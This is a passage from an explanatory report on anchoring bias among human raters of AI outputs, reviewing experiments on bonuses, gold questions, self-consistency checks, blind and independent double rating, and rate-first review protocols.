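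Study 3a used a subtler method, showing its 127 participants anchors that were either plausible or absurd. An absurd anchor reveals whether the true answer is higher or lower. For example, anyone who knows the television comedy *Seinfeld* will be confident that it started before 2005, but it is less obvious whether it started before or after 1995 (it started in 1989). Participants answered eight questions without a reward and then could revise their answers, with each accurate answer improving their odds of winning a $50 gift certificate. Study 3b asked 57 participants similar questions but offered only some of them money, at $1 for each answer close to the truth.

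Study 5 applied the same idea to anchors that people produce themselves. Some participants estimated the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human, and others the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both groups tended to start from normal human temperature, but only those asked about humans could be certain whether to adjust up or down. As before, all participants first answered without a reward and then revised their answers, this time for a chance to win a $100 gift card. Simmons and colleagues analysed 225 of the 331 participants, after excluding those who had looked up the answer, did not know normal human temperature or said they had not thought of it.

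| Study | People analysed | Effect of the reward when the direction was clear | Effect of the reward when it was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 249 | Further from the anchor (p = 0.03) | No clear change (p = 0.58) |
| 3a | 127 | 0.26 standard deviations further | 0.07 standard deviations closer |
| 3b | 57 | Further, but uncertain (p ≈ 0.08) | Closer, but uncertain (p ≈ 0.12) |
| 5 | 225 | 0.24 standard deviations further | 0.21 standard deviations closer |

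The standard deviations in the table describe how much people's revisions varied on each question, so they cannot be converted into changes in *w*. The p-values for Study 3b are double the published ones, which come from one-sided tests.

No single study here is very strong. In Study 2, the difference in the prize's effect between the two groups is barely statistically significant, and Study 3b is tiny. Studies 3a and 5 had no group that revised its answers without a reward, so people may have changed their answers partly because they were invited to look again. But that cannot easily explain why they moved away from some anchors and back towards others. One team ran all four studies, but the pattern was similar across different questions and rewards, so the explanation deserves to be taken seriously.

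Epley and Gilovich's results fit this explanation too. In another study, Simmons and colleagues asked 105 people how sure they were of the direction for the questions Epley and Gilovich had used. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.60 for self-generated anchors and 4.56 for provided ones. The apparent difference between the two kinds of anchor may therefore have been a difference in what people knew.

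This may also explain the Nairobi result. Students there had to decide for themselves whether the true answer was above or below the anchor, and the bonus gave them no information about that. But Enke and colleagues did not vary what students knew, so their experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

Students in Study 2 who knew which direction to adjust from the anchor showed less anchoring, whether or not they could win a prize. Their average anchoring index was 0.32, compared with 0.51 for students who didn't know the direction, combining students with and without a chance to win. Part of the reason is that someone who knows the direction won't adjust the wrong way. A developer who knows the direction might reduce anchoring more by giving raters a hint about it than by offering them a bonus.

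### A rater who sees 7 out of 10

A suggested score is usually plausible, so a rater who sees "7 out of 10" often can't be sure whether it is too high or too low. Suppose she would have given the output a 5 without the suggestion but gives it a 6 after seeing it, so her *w* is 0.5. The developer then offers a bonus for accuracy, and she looks at the output again.

If she is sure that 7 is too generous, she may decide that 6 is still too generous and lower her rating to 5.5, which reduces *w* to 0.25. If she isn't sure, she may start to worry that 6 is harsh and raise it to 6.5, which increases *w* to 0.75. The same bonus has halved the pull in one case and made it half as strong again in the other. (The figures are invented, and none of these experiments involved rating a model's output.)

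Raters should find it easiest to tell whether a suggested rating is too high or too low when it is badly wrong, such as a 9 for an answer that gets the question backwards. A bonus may therefore help them correct large errors but do little about suggestions that are off by a point or two.

If a developer knows how much its scoring model overrates outputs on average, it can subtract that error from the suggested scores before raters see them, instead of warning raters that the scores tend to run high. Raters still wouldn't know whether a particular 7 is too high, and neither would the developer, or it would not need the rating.

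Bonuses might do more to reduce anchoring on a rater's own last score. If she gave the previous answer a 6 and thinks this one is clearly better, she knows to score it higher, much as people know that Washington took office after 1776. A bonus could encourage her to move further from the 6. That would improve her accuracy if she usually moves too little, but Beck's example of the hateful tweets suggests that raters sometimes move too far from the previous item, and moving even further would make their scores less accurate.

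Distance from an anchor is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Several of the plausible anchors that Simmons and colleagues used were close to the right answer. In Study 3b, for example, participants saw 39°F as an anchor for the average January temperature in Boston, and the right answer was 36°F. People who moved back towards such an anchor when offered money for accuracy may have improved their estimates.

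### Online workers and dots

Students in a laboratory may respond to money differently from the online workers who do much of the world's rating. Horton (2012), in *The dot-guessing game*, studied estimation as crowd work, using the simple task of guessing how many dots are in an image. The task has a definite answer that workers can't look up.

In Horton's first experiment, workers said whether an image had more or fewer dots than a randomly chosen number, then guessed how many it had. Horton reports that the random number strongly anchored their guesses. *Estimating quantities from several hundred to several thousand* (2022), a blog post that re-analyses Horton's data, reports that the anchor alone explained 11% of the variation in guesses among 196 workers shown 500 dots. On the post's fitted curve, doubling the anchor raises the guess by about 26%.

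Horton's second experiment had no anchor and let workers choose how they were paid. They could take a fixed $2.50 or a contract that paid $5.00 if their guess was in the more accurate half. For someone with an even chance of reaching that half, both options pay the same on average, so the riskier contract should have attracted people who expected to do well. Those who chose it were no more accurate than the others, but they were more likely to be men, which Horton attributes to a greater tolerance of risk.

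Horton did not test whether pay protects online workers from anchors, so the two experiments can't be combined to conclude that it doesn't. He also let workers choose their own contract, so we can't tell from his results what would happen if a developer put everyone on a bonus. A proper test would randomly assign both the anchor and the pay, as Enke and colleagues did, and check whether the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was smaller among workers who could earn more.

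The blog post suggests a simpler reason why the incentive contract failed: workers never learned how accurate their guesses were. Someone who doesn't know that they always guess low can't improve by trying harder. By the post's count, of the 86 people who judged three or more images, 44% always guessed too low and 16% always guessed too high.

### When there is no answer to pay for

All of these experiments used questions with checkable answers. Enke and colleagues chose their tasks partly because the answers could be checked. Preference ratings usually have no correct answer to check against, so a developer has to base the bonus on something else.

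Paying raters for agreeing with each other is the cheapest substitute for paying for accuracy, but it rewards following a shared anchor. If a suggested score of 80 has pulled the other raters up to 66, a rater who correctly gives 60 loses money. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) note in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* that adding more workers cannot correct a systematic bias, and they test a bonus scheme called the Peer Truth Serum to address this problem.

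The phone-digit anchors in Nairobi were also uninformative, so any reduction in their pull would have been an improvement. That isn't true of informative suggestions. If the best weight for a suggestion is 0.2 and a rater has been giving it only 0.05, an effective bonus will raise *w*. An experiment on paid ratings therefore has to measure accuracy as well as the pull of the anchor. Otherwise, a bonus that improved accuracy could be mistaken for a failure because it increased the anchor's pull.

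Some differences between the laboratory and rating work suggest that bonuses could help raters more. With the standard bonus, the students in Nairobi spent more than a minute and a half on each of their two anchoring questions, so carelessness was probably not their main problem. A contractor paid per item who has spent hours approving suggested labels every few seconds has much more room to improve, because simply reading the output would catch some of the errors. A bonus could encourage that reading even if it did not reduce anchoring in raters who were already paying attention.

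## Bonuses in paid labelling work

Bonuses improve some kinds of paid online work and make no difference to others. When researchers offered a bonus to some people checking an AI's suggested answers, those people accepted about as many wrong answers as people without one. A badly designed bonus could make anchoring worse, because raters who follow the number on the screen score higher on several common measures of quality.

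### Which tasks respond to a bonus

Early studies of crowdworkers disagreed about whether bonuses work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) describes several of them. Harris (2011) found that workers offered bonuses judged the relevance of résumés better and spent longer on them. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen pay schemes and found little difference in quality. Four of the schemes made $0.03 depend on quality, on top of base pay of $0.30. Of these four, only the one that penalised workers for disagreeing with each other produced work that differed significantly from the control group's. Yin and colleagues (2013) offered bonuses of $0.04, $0.08, $0.16 or $0.32 on base pay of $0.01 per task, and found that the size of the bonus made no difference.

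Ho and colleagues ran their own experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out why the results differed. In the first, 1,000 workers earned $0.50 for proofreading an article in which the team had planted 20 typos. Workers who could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found caught 1.3 more on average than workers offered no bonus. In a follow-up, a bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect, but larger bonuses helped, and each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found.

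The size of the bonus may therefore explain the earlier disagreement. Shaw's team offered a bonus of only 10% of base pay, which may have been too little to notice. Yin's smallest bonus was four times the base pay, so it may already have got everyone's best work. Yin's team gave every group a bonus, so their results cannot show whether the bonuses helped.

The size of the bonus mattered more than the target for earning it. Workers found about as many typos when they had to match 25% of what other workers found as when they had to match 75%. A target of 100% gave no clear improvement over no bonus, perhaps because some workers gave up.

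Giving everyone the extra $1 unconditionally worked as well as the performance bonus, but it cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. Ho and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers treat all pay as partly conditional, since the person who posts a task can refuse to pay for poor work. To test this, they guaranteed payment to some workers who had no bonus, as long as they found at least one typo. These workers found 1.5 fewer typos than workers without the guarantee. Crowdworkers on flat pay may already feel some pressure to do well, so a bonus may add less.

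The team then offered a $1 bonus for three other tasks.

| Task | Needed for the bonus | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 75% of the typos that others found | Yes | 1.3 more typos out of 20 |
| Spotting differences between images | 80% of 20 pairs right | Yes | More pairs right |
| Copying out handwriting | 90% of the words right in one of two images | No | No significant difference |
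| Transcribing accented speech | 80%, 85% or 90% of the words right | No | No significant difference |

Bonuses helped only on tasks where workers who spent longer did better, which Ho and colleagues take as a sign that effort improves the work. Workers transcribing handwriting had little room to improve, because they already got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus. Those transcribing speech got only 75.4% right without one, so they had more room to improve but were probably limited by what they could make out. Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial on flat pay before offering a bonus, to see whether slower workers do better. The trial can be misleading, because careful people may be both slower and more accurate.

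None of these tasks showed a suggested answer, so they test whether a bonus increases effort, not whether effort weakens an anchor. The students in Nairobi worked longer for a very large bonus but were just as anchored.

### Checking an AI's figures

Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to people who could see suggested answers. In their experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 Prolific workers in the United States checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure labelled correct "according to the AI" for a particular year and type of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity. The worker marked the figure right or wrong. The researchers had in fact prepared the suggestions by hand, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

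Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the same three always came first. The researchers varied three things at random, which gave eight groups:

- Some workers could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%, and the others had no bonus.
- Some had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion wrong, and the others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.

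The results come from the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or undercorrection. Workers who could win it marked slightly more suggestions as wrong, including some correct ones, but Beck and colleagues consider the difference too small to matter.

However, the offer was worth only about £0.075 to an average worker, who had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75. That is 4% of the £1.95 base pay. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, the $1 bonus paid out an average of $0.47 per worker, or 94% of base pay. Beck's bonus was closer in value to the five-cent one that had little effect on proofreaders. It also went to the top 10%, so workers couldn't know in advance what score would earn it. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, and that workers may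 already have been doing their best. The experiment is good evidence that a small prize for top performers does little, but weaker evidence about a larger bonus that most raters could expect to earn.

Workers rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Since the requirement only made rejecting a suggestion more work, this suggests that saving effort is one reason people accept suggestions.

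The effect of the requirement on overall accuracy is less clear. In a simple comparison, accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028), but Beck and colleagues found no change after adjusting for the workers' demographics, attitudes to AI and time on the task. They describe the requirement mainly as a problem because it discourages corrections, but neither analysis found that it made the labels less accurate overall.

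Whether such a requirement helps depends on how often the suggestions are right. If *r* is the share of suggestions that are right, then

accuracy = 1 − *r* × (share of right suggestions rejected) − (1 − *r*) × (share of wrong suggestions accepted)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the requirement makes workers accept 6 percentage points more of the right suggestions and 3 points more of the wrong ones. With Beck's mix of three right suggestions and four wrong ones, accuracy would rise by about 1 point. It would rise by about 5 points if 90% of the suggestions were right, and fall by about 1 point if only 20% were. A developer might still prefer to avoid the extra undercorrection, because averaging won't remove errors that raters share.

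Workers who began with three wrong suggestions were about as likely to accept later suggestions as workers who began with three right ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each table afresh. Many workers may instead never have noticed the early errors, since the published procedure doesn't mention any feedback between tables.

### What the workers missed

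Some kinds of error were much easier to catch than others. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or type of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions in the instructions. On another table, the suggestion was right, but seeing this required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from electricity. Only 21% of workers got that one right, which, like the 31%, is below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

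A bonus may get people to read a table more carefully, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. Time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy in Beck's raw data, so based on Ho and colleagues' trial, we would have expected a bonus not to help. But after adjusting for workers' characteristics, slower workers were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong suggestions, so extra care may have helped a little.

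Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. About a week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics rejected more of the right suggestions, but this lowered their accuracy only slightly because most of the suggestions were wrong. With a model that is nearly always right, the same scepticism could lower accuracy. Because the experiment measured attitudes without changing them, it can't show whether making raters more sceptical would improve their work.

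Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views. Beck and colleagues point out that a developer recruiting online in the United States would normally get these workers.

Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, because Beck and colleagues could not include a group that worked without them. The results therefore show how often people accept wrong figures, but not how often they do so because of the suggestion. Someone who misunderstood the definitions might have picked the same wrong figure from the table unaided. Marking a figure right or wrong also cannot capture cases where a suggestion moves someone's answer only part of the way towards it.

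### Paying for care that a developer cannot see

A developer can see a rater's answers but not how much thought went into them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (here the developer) sets the pay and the agent (the rater) then decides how hard to work. Two papers from largely the same team apply this economic model to raters who choose between two chatbot responses.

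*How Humans Help LLMs* models a rater who considers some items properly and tosses a coin for the rest. The developer wants to know the share she considers properly, *e*. It could have an expert check some of her answers, but preferences often have no right answer, so it takes many checks to tell careful raters from careless ones. The paper's calculations suggest 100 to 500 checks per rater on three of four public datasets, even in ideal conditions. A developer that could pay for that many expert checks could have the experts do the rating instead.

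The paper instead proposes self-consistency checks, in which the rater unknowingly sees some items twice and the developer counts how often her two answers match. If *d* is the chance that she changes her mind about an item that she considers properly both times, then

match rate = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × ½

The ½ appears because two coin tosses match half the time. In one set of simulations, *d* is 0.01. A fully careful rater then matches herself on about 99 of 100 repeated items, while a rater who is careful 80% of the time matches on about 89. A few dozen repeated items would usually reveal a gap of that size.

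Real preferences may be much less stable. In the chatbot memory study, raters who repeated the task after three days matched their first answers only 68% of the time. If those raters were fully careful, *d* was 0.32. Over 100 repeated items, a fully careful rater would then be expected to match 68 times, and one who is careful 80% of the time would be expected to match 64 times. Chance could easily hide a 4-point gap. Repeating items sooner would make *d* smaller, but partly because raters would remember their first answers.

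Once the developer has counted the matches, it can pay a fixed bonus to anyone who reaches a target, such as 90 out of 100, or make pay rise with every match. Either way, a careful rater may earn less because of bad luck, and raters who dislike this risk will want higher pay. The more items the developer repeats, the less it loses compared with being able to see exactly how careful each rater is.

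If *n* is the number of repeated items, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* when pay rises with every match, but only to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with a fixed bonus. Going from 100 repeated items to 10,000 would cut the loss by a factor of about 100 with pay per match and about 14 with a fixed bonus. The fixed bonus does worse because a rater who is likely to reach the target has little reason to take more care. These formulas describe large *n*, so they don't show which rule is better for a developer that repeats only 20 items.

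Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use gold items instead of repeated ones. The developer estimates how careful a rater is from her answers to the gold items, and pays a fixed bonus if the estimate is high enough. Gold items need clear answers. They must also look like the other items, or raters will take care only when they recognise a gold item.

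To find suitable items, Liu and colleagues run a reward model over pairs of responses. The model scores both responses and converts the difference into a probability that people would prefer the first one:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(second score − first score))

If the first response scores 4 points higher, for example, the probability is about 98%. The developer picks the pairs with probabilities closest to 0 or 100%, and experts can then remove any that seem doubtful. On most of the six datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, the model's choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of cases among the 10% of pairs with the most extreme probabilities.

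Liu and colleagues tested gold items on 90 people from Prolific, who each chose the safer of two chatbot responses for nine prompts. Two of the nine were gold items, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold items looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two items with an added instruction to choose a particular response, as in the attention checks that many surveys use.

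With the disguised gold items, people who earned the bonus were right on 92.2% of the other seven prompts, compared with 81.1% for those who didn't. With the obvious ones, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that disguised items are better at identifying careful raters.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two gaps, 11.1 and 7.0 points, differ by only about 4 points. With so few people answering seven questions each, the standard error of that difference is roughly 5 points or more. Because Liu and colleagues offered everyone the bonus, their experiment also doesn't test whether a bonus makes raters more careful.

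Gold items are also a weak check on anchoring because they are designed to have clear answers, whereas a displayed score probably has the most influence on close calls. A rater could pass every gold item and still follow the displayed scores whenever she was unsure. The other seven prompts in this experiment had fairly clear answers too, so the results provide little evidence about how the same people would have handled close calls.

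### When a bonus rewards anchoring

Suppose several raters privately think an output deserves 60, but a suggested score of 80 and a *w* of 0.5 lead them to write 70. If the developer pays a bonus to anyone whose score is within 8 points of the other raters' average, a rater who resists the suggestion and writes 60 doesn't get the bonus.

Suppose raters see a suggested rating of 80 and earn a bonus for matching each other's ratings. A rater who isn't anchored by the suggestion may still write 70 if she expects the others to. If all the raters think this way, their ratings could drift up to 80, because they would collect every bonus by copying the suggestion, without reading the output.

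The developer may also pay more for worse ratings. Suppose three raters privately think an output deserves 50, 60 and 70, and 60 is right. Without a suggestion, only the middle rater is within 8 points of the average of the other two, so the developer pays one bonus. With a suggestion of 80 and a *w* of 0.5, they write 65, 70 and 75. All three are close enough to earn the bonus, although their average has moved from 60 to 70.

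The table compares ways of awarding the bonus, using the first example and the same 8-point limit.

| What earns the bonus | Rater pulled halfway to 80 (writes 70) | Rater who ignores the 80 (writes 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with raters who saw the 80 and average 70 | Bonus | No bonus |
| Agreeing with raters who saw no suggestion and average 60 | No bonus | Bonus |
| Matching a gold answer of 70, set with the 80 in view | Bonus | No bonus |
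| Matching a gold answer of 60, set without seeing the 80 | No bonus | Bonus |
| Giving the same rating twice, with 80 shown both times | Bonus | Bonus |
| Giving the same rating twice, with 80 shown first and 40 later | No bonus (70, then 50) | Bonus |

Paying raters for agreement is safe only if they form their opinions separately. The proofreaders in Ho and colleagues' experiment earned a bonus for finding typos that other workers also found, and this worked well because everyone searched the article without help. If a spelling checker had marked some typos in advance, workers could have earned much of the bonus by copying its marks. The one scheme that stood out in Shaw's experiment also relied on agreement, so a developer who copies it should first check what raters can see.

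Self-consistency checks can reward raters for following the suggestion when the same one appears both times. The table doesn't show this effect because it assumes that raters' opinions stay the same. Suppose that a rater privately thinks an output deserves 55 the first time and 65 the second. If she ignores the suggestion, her two ratings are 10 points apart and she loses the bonus. With a *w* of 0.5, she writes 67.5 and then 72.5, which are close enough to earn it.

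Suggested labels could even turn the check in *How Humans Help LLMs* upside down. The model assumes that careless raters toss a coin, but when the form suggests an answer, accepting it is easier. A rater who does that on every item she doesn't consider properly will always match herself on those items, provided the suggestion stays the same. If the suggestions don't influence her on the items she does consider, the match rate becomes

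match rate = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × 1 = 1 − *e* × *d*

The rate at which a rater matches her own earlier labels falls as she takes more care. If *d*, the chance that a fully careful rater labels an item differently the second time, is 0.05, she matches herself 95% of the time. A rater who is careful half of the time matches herself 97.5% of the time, and one who never reads anything does so 100% of the time. A bonus for at least 97 matches out of 100 would go to the rater who reads nothing, and the careful rater would often miss it.

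Gold items fail in a similar way if one model selects them and another like it suggests the labels. The pairs that are easiest for one reward model are probably ones the other labels correctly, so a rater could pass by accepting every suggestion. Developers can prevent this by including gold items shown with a wrong suggestion, like the planted errors in Beck's experiment, as long as the people who set the gold answers didn't see the suggestions. If 5 of 20 gold items have wrong suggestions, a rater who accepts every suggestion scores 75%, so the pass mark has to be higher.

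## Review protocols that limit anchoring

Developers can try to limit anchoring by changing what raters see or when they see it, whereas bonuses reward raters for resisting an anchor they still see. Some of the best evidence on this comes from government statistics offices, where clerks have checked each other's classifications for decades.

### Hiding earlier scores

In blind rating, the rater sees the prompt, the output and the guidelines, but no earlier score or suggested label. This removes the anchor, so it should work whatever causes anchoring. The main drawback is that rating takes longer. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation study, raters took more than twice as long per marked error when a model had not marked likely errors first.

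After collecting blind ratings, a developer can still use the information in the model's score by averaging it in, with a weight that suits its accuracy, and can change that weight later. If raters see the score while rating, it affects their ratings by an unknown amount that the developer can't remove.

A suggestion may point to something the rater has missed, a benefit that averaging can't provide. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the most useful display showed search results and quotations but no verdict. Developers may therefore get much of this benefit by showing raters the evidence and hiding the model's conclusion.

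Raters can also influence each other, though the evidence from academic peer review is mixed. In one experiment, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented colleagues, but a randomised trial at a machine-learning conference found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) describe both studies in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*.

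### When a reviewer sees the first score

Many projects have a second person check the first rater's work. Survey statisticians call this dependent verification if the checker sees the first answer, and independent verification if not. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports a rule of thumb that checkers who see the first rater's answers leave half of the wrong ones unchanged.

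In Sweden's 1965 census, clerks sorted people's written answers into numbered categories, such as industries, and checkers reviewed the codes. To evaluate the checking, three skilled clerks classified a sample again without seeing the earlier codes, and the majority's choice counted as correct. In one part of the sample, checkers had cut the errors from 19 to 9 on an easy question, about a person's relationship to the head of the household, but only from 80 to 53 on industry, a much harder question.

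Checking added more than 20% to the cost of the original work. Lyberg warns that the method probably understates how well the checkers did, because it counts some codes as errors even though one of the skilled clerks had also chosen them.

*A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) compared several ways of checking the medical coding of 8,973 American death certificates. Clerks had assigned nearly 28,000 numerical codes, one for each medical condition a doctor had listed. Experts who could not see the earlier codes then set the standard, by which the clerks had made 1,180 errors.

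Checkers who could see the clerks' codes caught 811 of the clerks' errors and missed 369 (31%). They also marked 357 correct codes as wrong. The misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so the checkers put the clerks' error rate at 4.24%, close to the experts' 4.27%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have thought the checking was nearly perfect.

These checkers probably did better than usual because they knew someone would review their work. In an earlier year, the office had paid cash awards for high output, and a checker had to retype a record only if she changed it, so agreeing was quicker. Harris and French cite other studies in which checkers missed between 30% and 70% of errors, depending on how hard the coding was.

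The experts' own results give a cleaner test of anchoring. Each of the six experts worked on some batches without seeing any earlier codes, and on others with the codes of the original clerk and one other person. Harris and French assigned the batches at random. Not counting their mistaken corrections, the experts found errors in 4.27% of the clerks' codes when they worked blind and 3.60% when they could see earlier codes.

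Seeing earlier codes also had a benefit, because experts who saw them wrongly marked 140 codes as errors, compared with 303 for experts who worked blind. The comparison is a little unfair to blind work, because Harris and French decided which expert was right partly by looking at the same codes that the non-blind expert had seen.

People who classify death certificates and industries use detailed codebooks, and most items have a right answer. Raters of chatbot replies usually have less guidance, so seeing a first score may well influence their reviewers more.

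If a developer lets reviewers see the first score, Lyberg suggests having the best people score first. Suppose that good clerks make errors on 10% of items and weaker ones on 20%, and that either group catches half of the errors when reviewing the other's work. Then 10% of the finished items are wrong if the weaker clerks go first, compared with 5% if the good clerks do. Swedish census planners twice proposed putting the good clerks first, but Lyberg reports that managers resisted it.

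### Two separate ratings and a third person

Independent double rating has two people rate each item without seeing each other's scores, and a third person settles disagreements. Lyberg points out that this is cheaper than always using three people, since a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. The average number of ratings per item is

2 + share of items on which the first two raters disagree

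For the death certificates, where two clerks disagreed on about 7% of codes, this comes to 2.07. The two raters in *RideWay* disagreed on about 22% of pairs, so the figure would be 2.22. Besides the extra cost, the developer has to wait longer to find out that someone's work is getting worse.

A third person who reviews only the items on which the first two disagree will miss any errors in the items on which they agree. When Harris and French's experts reviewed every code, they marked 4.11% of the original clerk's codes as errors. They would have marked 3.05% if they had reviewed only the disagreements, so about a quarter of the errors were in codes that two people had chosen separately.

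Lyberg gives an example of how two clerks can agree on the wrong code. The instructions might assign code 111 to diagnosis X, then change it to 123 if diagnosis Y is also present. Two clerks who stop reading after the first instruction will agree on 111, and can outvote a careful colleague who writes 123. To catch such errors, the developer can send the third person a random sample of agreed items as well.

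A two-to-one majority can also be wrong. When two clerks chose one code and a third chose another, the independent expert accepted the majority's code about 80% of the time and the minority's 23% of the time. The figures overlap because she sometimes accepted both. People can often reasonably disagree about how to rate a chatbot's answer, so it makes sense to keep the minority's rating in the dataset.

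With numerical scores, the third rater can be anchored too. Someone who sees a 4 and an 8 may settle on 6 just because it lies between them. A developer can avoid this by having the third rater score the output without seeing the first two scores, then taking the median of all three.

### Rating first, looking afterwards

In a rate-first protocol, the rater gives a score, sees the suggestion, and can then revise the score. *WhoSaidIt* used a similar protocol for labels. This adds one step, but it gives the developer a blind rating and the rater a chance to correct it. The rater's own first score can also become an anchor, just as Tversky and Kahneman's students stayed too close to the product of the first few numbers.

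Liu and colleagues tested whether peer reviewers anchor on their first scores. They recruited 108 PhD holders and PhD students who had recently published in a field related to computer science. They told participants that the study was about new types of media, then had each one review the same invented paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products in online shops.

The paper's main result was in an animated figure. Half of the reviewers saw the animation, in which the tool raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The others saw only a frozen first frame, in which the score rose to just 2.23. After this second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their scores. The fault gave them no reason to mark the paper's authors down, and both groups had now seen the same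 paper.

| Score | Frozen figure, first score | Frozen figure, revised score | Animation from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the animation from the start (p = 0.61 for both). On the overall score, the reviewers closed three-quarters of the gap, which would make *w* 0.25 towards their own first score. But the remaining difference is so small that it could easily be chance, so on the evidence they closed the whole gap.

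The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on the overall score. Liu and colleagues had planned to detect a gap of 0.25 points, but scores varied more than they expected. By the standard formula, a trial with 54 people in each group had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 points, or about 0.6 if scores had varied only as much as expected. The frozen figure had lowered overall scores by only 0.52 points, so the trial might have missed the effect even if nobody had revised their score.

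The evidence score is more informative. The frozen figure clearly lowered it at first (p = 0.0096), but the gap disappeared after the revision. Complete anchoring is therefore unlikely, though reviewers may still have been mildly anchored.

Among the 13 least confident reviewers in each group, revised overall scores averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for those who had seen the animation from the start. Confident reviewers averaged 6.00 in both groups. The samples are far too small to be conclusive, but the pattern fits other evidence that uncertain people are easier to anchor.

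Revising a rating after seeing a suggestion may also be harder than what these reviewers did, because they had new evidence that clearly supported a higher score. A rater who gives an answer a 5 and then sees that a model gave it a 7 learns nothing new about the answer itself, and may not know whether to change the rating.

A rater who never changes her first score after seeing the suggested one leaves the developer no worse off than blind rating would. The bigger danger is that she replaces a good first score with a bad suggestion. The developer should therefore store both scores and use gold items, whose correct scores are known, to check whether revisions improve accuracy. Any bonus should depend on the first score, or raters may enter a careless one and then copy the suggestion.

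### The objection that raters need help

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* (Dietz, 2026) argues that both common ways of using people to check an AI judge (a language model that scores outputs) work badly. People asked to correct the judge's scores tend to approve them even when the scores are wrong. Developers often feed the corrections back to the judge as examples, so the judge learns partly from its own scores.

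Having people grade first removes the anchor but leaves them without support on a difficult task. Dietz argues that people are not good at reducing a long answer and complicated criteria to one number. They interpret the criteria differently and overlook relevant information. They also change their criteria as they see more outputs, which Shankar and colleagues (2024) call criteria drift. Some of these errors are systematic, so averaging scores from more raters won't remove them.

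In one protocol, experts list the information a good answer needs, and a language model looks for it in the outputs. For a question about treating a minor burn, for example, a nurse might list "cool it under running water" and "don't put ice on it". The model could then check thousands of answers for both points. Because the nurse never sees any scores, they can't anchor her judgment.

Dietz argues for this approach without testing it in an experiment, and she is developing tools of this kind. The approach suits factual answers best, since a list of required facts won't show whether a joke is funny or a reply is condescending. The model can also make mistakes when matching the points to the answers.

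Dietz also wants to let a model help write the list while leaving the initiative to the expert, but this could bring anchoring back. In Choi and colleagues' study, experts finished with far fewer topics when they started from GPT-4's list, so experts should probably write their own list before they see any suggestions.

### Separate screens, warnings and counter-arguments

Some protocols leave the anchor in place and try to weaken its effect. Putting each question on its own screen may stop a rater's answer to one question from influencing the next, but it requires more clicks. It also doesn't address the influence of a reference score that appears on every screen. In Santhanam and colleagues' chatbot experiment, raters who answered on separate screens still gave higher ratings when they saw the reference score.

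Warnings are easy to add, but there is little reason to expect them to help much. Epley and Gilovich found that warnings did not help people who had been given an anchor. Neither a warning nor a bonus shows raters whether the suggestion is too high or too low.

With "consider the opposite," raters think of reasons why the anchor may be wrong. This is more specific than a simple warning and has better support, since Chapman and Johnson found that anchoring weakened when people thought about how an item differed from the anchor. Nobody seems to have tested it on ratings of model outputs, though.

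A rater who sees a suggested score of 7 could write down the best reason for a lower score and the best reason for a higher one. Asking for only one of these would push ratings in a direction the developer chose. Raters who accept the suggestion should have to answer too, because workers in Beck and colleagues' study rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one took more work.

NVIDIA's raters already explain each choice in a sentence or two, so changing what they write about might add little time. A developer would still need to check accuracy, since the exercise could lead raters to reject a correct suggestion.

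In a position paper in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop*, Ho and Yin sort methods for limiting bias by when they are used. Before rating, a developer can warn raters about bias or give them a break. During rating, a checklist can structure their thinking. Afterwards, raters can examine competing explanations or talk to other raters.

Ho and Yin report no results, but they propose randomised experiments that would measure cost, time and burnout as well as bias. They also point out that these methods can break the assumption, behind many ways of combining ratings, that raters' answers are independent. Discussion between raters is one example.

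### An AI judge as the second reader

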